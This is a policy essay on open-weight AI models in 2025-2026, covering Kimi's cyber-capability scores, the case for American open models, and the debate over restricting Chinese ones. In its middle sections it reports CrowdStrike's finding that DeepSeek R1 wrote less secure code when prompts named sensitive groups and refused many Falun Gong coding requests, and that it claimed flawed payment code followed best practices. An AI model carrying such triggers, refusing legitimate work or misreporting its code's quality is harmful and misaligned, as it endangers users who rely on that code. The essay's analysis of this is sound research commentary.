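The removals had a modest effect. The score rose by almost 48 points from Kimi K3's and would have risen by 57 without them, so they prevented about a sixth of the increase. A model that is very good at programming will probably be fairly good at finding ways to break programs. The removals may also have made the model less useful to defenders, who need some of the same skills.

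The safeguards lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by nine and a half points, taking it from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. This reduced marginal risk more than the size of the drop suggests, because Kimi then gave attackers less that they couldn't already get from a model they could download.

The scores also show a weakness in testing models before release. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training. A test of Kimi K3 in July would not have shown what the model could do after three more months of work. Few outsiders could afford training on that scale, but those who can are able to start from the released weights.

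Moonshot offered something like the stopping rule that Wagner left out. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company said it did not want its open models to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule is better than nothing, but it is loose. If the frontier includes closed models, an open developer can publish almost anything as long as OpenAI or Anthropic has something stronger behind its safeguards. A stricter rule would compare each new model with what people can already download, and would set an upper limit so that small increases couldn't continue indefinitely.

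Governments have begun the tracking Wagner asked for. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But they did not set a score at which Moonshot should have withheld the weights.

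## Chinese open models and the case for American ones

Even if the two institutes had set such a score, neither government could have ordered Moonshot, a company in Beijing, to keep its weights private. DeepSeek had made this problem hard to ignore in January 2025. Wagner at first treated its model as good news for openness, but by the end of that year she was citing a flaw in it as a reason for Americans to publish their own models. The study she cited is a good reason to test Chinese models carefully, but the best arguments for American open models are about control and secure supply.

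### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering. On the Just Security podcast, host Brianna Rosen described R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 and reportedly 20 to 50 times cheaper. OpenAI had made o1 generally available only the month before R1's release. DeepSeek's chat app overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

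Some of the reaction to DeepSeek was exaggerated. Heim pointed out that many people had misread the training cost the company gave for V3, an earlier model. The figure covered only the final training run and left out hardware, salaries and experiments. He and Wagner thought DeepSeek had made real innovations but its efficiency roughly followed existing trends.

The effect on the argument about open weights lasted longer. If Congress had barred American companies in 2024 from publishing any model better than Llama 3.1, an attacker could still have downloaded R1 from January 2025. The rule could have blocked the release of an American model stronger than any Chinese one, but its value would have depended on what companies outside American control decided to publish.

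*Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture by Lambert (2026), gives a timeline of key open-weight releases. Four of the eight releases from 2023 and 2024 are Meta's, and two are DeepSeek's. Nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Wagner in February 2025

Wagner called DeepSeek "a global flashpoint for AI development and diffusion", mainly because it made people outside the industry pay attention. She also cited it in support of openness, noting that researchers had rushed to build on it.

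Rosen asked Wagner about the risks to users. She said people could protect their privacy by running an open model on their own device, so they don't have to send data to China, but conceded that many might not know how. She took the screenshots of DeepSeek failing to answer questions about Tiananmen Square as a sign that users knew the model was censored. She was "not sure what the risk would be" in merely using the model, but expected "downstream consequences" that nobody had fully considered.

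Her answer on privacy is correct, but R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary laptop. People with modest hardware have to run a distilled version, a smaller existing model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

### What CrowdStrike found

In a short post in December 2025, Wagner cited research by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike as showing why American open models are "urgently needed". CrowdStrike had published the research, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the month before.

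CrowdStrike ran R1 itself, so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the customer. In one version, R1 was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 such variations, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model graded the security of the code. Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

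With no such detail in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of eight percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%".

This number could be due to chance. Each variation got 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. A gap of that size would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time, so you would expect a few among 120 variations. CrowdStrike reported that several variations had statistically significant effects, but not whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern is harder to explain by chance, since the mentions that made the code worse included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government.

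Two other results support the same conclusion. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after drafting a detailed plan, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike also asked R1 several times to build a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe security holes. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page. The sites R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

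CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write bad code on purpose. It guesses that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. So the study is not evidence of a deliberate backdoor. It also covers only one model family from early 2025, and CrowdStrike warned that other companies' models may have their own triggers.

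### What changed in her position

The study undercuts both of Wagner's reassurances from February. Running R1 on your own computer keeps your data there, but it doesn't remove the bias, which is in the weights. The distilled version that CrowdStrike tested often had even stronger biases. And although anyone can see a chatbot avoid a question about Tiananmen Square, few people would notice a security flaw in a program. In one test, R1 produced badly flawed payment code with a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

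So Wagner had a good reason to worry more about Chinese models in December than in February. But CrowdStrike advised companies to test any coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use it. It did not conclude that they should use American models. Wagner had said something similar on the podcast about the advantage of open models, and CrowdStrike's own work is a good example because it required access to the weights.

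American origin is also a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. The distilled model in the study was a version of Meta's Llama that had apparently picked up the bias from DeepSeek's answers.

Wagner still wanted openness in the second statement, but the model's country of origin had come to matter too. Little more can be concluded from the two statements, because one was a set of answers to a host's questions and the other was a brief comment on a single study. She may have preferred American models all along. In calling for them, she also didn't say who should pay for them, how capable they should be or whether the government should restrict Chinese ones.

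Others made the case at greater length. Lambert, an AI researcher, campaigned in 2025 for more American investment in open models, and first called the campaign the "American DeepSeek Project". Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* presents it as a response to America becoming less relevant in open models compared with China.

### Whether the world will depend on Chinese AI

Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer who appeared on the podcast with Wagner, made a geopolitical argument that she did not. He feared the United States would build the most impressive models while the rest of the world ran on Chinese ones, which would give China influence over the values built into everyday technology. Eastern European countries with second-tier status under American chip-export rules had told him they might turn to open models, and he thought China's were the best available.

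Heim agreed with much of this but doubted that models are hard to switch away from. If Meta released something better than DeepSeek tomorrow, he said, many users would quickly switch. He was more worried about data centers, electricity, 5G networks and phones, which are hard to replace once a country has bought them from China. Chinese models could then come with the equipment. He still thought good American open models might be "a key advantage" as part of a wider offer.

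Chinese models have spread since then. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any family. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service and that the coding tool Cursor built a model on Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

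This partly supports McBride, but it fits Heim's view at least as well. Developers moved to Chinese models within about two years, so they could presumably move away. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, so it has adopted the models without Chinese infrastructure. Switching is more expensive, though, for a company that has heavily adapted a model. Thomson Reuters, for instance, "substantially retrained" its copy of Qwen and would have to repeat that work.

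### Who leads in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open model, he counted back from the release of its weights to the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on the same index.

| Open model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
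| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

By this measure, R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1 405B had been six months earlier. It was alarming because a Chinese company had published it.

A lag also grows every day until the next release. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. The best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

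Other measures show somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 across many abilities. Barry puts the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public scores may therefore understate the gap. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models that closed labs haven't released.

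Meta, the company at the center of the SB 1047 dispute, still publishes some weights. AsiaOne lists Meta's Muse Glimmer among American open-weight models, along with Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. But the listing doesn't show that Meta releases its strongest model, and Raschka ranks an Amazon model first among the American ones.

### From risky Chinese models to American ones

If American companies release open models to compete with Chinese ones, rivals can download the American models too. McBride recalled that senior lawmakers had called the Chinese military's use of an old Llama model a national security threat. The usual reply is that China already has good models of its own. This is convincing for a model like Ergo, which is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would not be for an American model far ahead of Kimi, because its release would give the Chinese military, and everyone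 else, a better model than they already had. The case for American open models is therefore strongest when they are about as good as the best Chinese ones, because they would give buyers a real alternative and add little to what attackers can already get.

A company that distrusts Chinese weights could also pay for a closed American model. Many do, and for them that may be enough. But closed models cost more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on one index in September, at 60% of the price. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work, as Hugging Face found after its July break-in. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites the same case.

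A government can also cut off access to a closed model, but it can't switch off weights that a company already has on its own servers. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 under an export-control order. Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks, and The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that this led many companies to examine their dependence on individual labs and to try open models.

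These are good reasons to want open weights, but they also apply to Chinese ones. The case for American weights needs another reason, and the best candidate is access to future models. The Economist also reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreigners' downloads. Companies could keep the Chinese models they already had, but those would soon be out of date. An American open model would protect them from both governments' decisions better than a closed American model or a Chinese open one, though not completely, since Washington could restrict the next American release too.

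The CrowdStrike study could equally support a ban on Chinese models. Wagner's conclusion doesn't rule that out, because a government could both ban Chinese models and fund American ones. Xu and Lambert oppose a ban in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed, arguing that restrictions would hurt American startups and push other countries toward China's models. The Open Source Initiative adds in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that a ban would make Chinese models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else".

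The point about startups is strong as long as the best American open model remains three months behind. Visibility is an argument only against a broad ban. A government could ban Chinese models from power stations or federal agencies and still let researchers download them, so CrowdStrike could have done its study under such a rule.

### The dispute over restrictions in 2026

The argument intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials considered procurement limits, security warnings and other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without necessarily banning them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List in 2025.

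Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicized the industry letter against "premature restrictions", and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's version by August 3. One of them was CrowdStrike, which produced the study Wagner cited, so it does not seem to think its findings justify broad restrictions. Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that opponents of a ban also had business reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies like Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want cheaper ones.

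Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". He would rather limit chip exports to China, stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, and require stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed.

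No general ban followed. In October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put the companies on the Entity List over the copying allegations. Zhou described a narrower approach that included procurement bans and support for American open models. In November, AsiaOne reported that officials were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own infrastructure.

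CrowdStrike's results support him on that point. But customers would learn from a label only where a model came from, not whether the company had retrained it, as Thomson Reuters did, or tested it for the kind of flaw CrowdStrike found.

Wagner is not known to have commented publicly on any of these proposals. Andreessen Horowitz, for which she scouts, signed the July letter, and the Abundance Institute and ARC Prize did not, but none of this shows what she thinks of a ban. Her December post supports building American open models, a position compatible with a ban, a disclosure rule or no restrictions.
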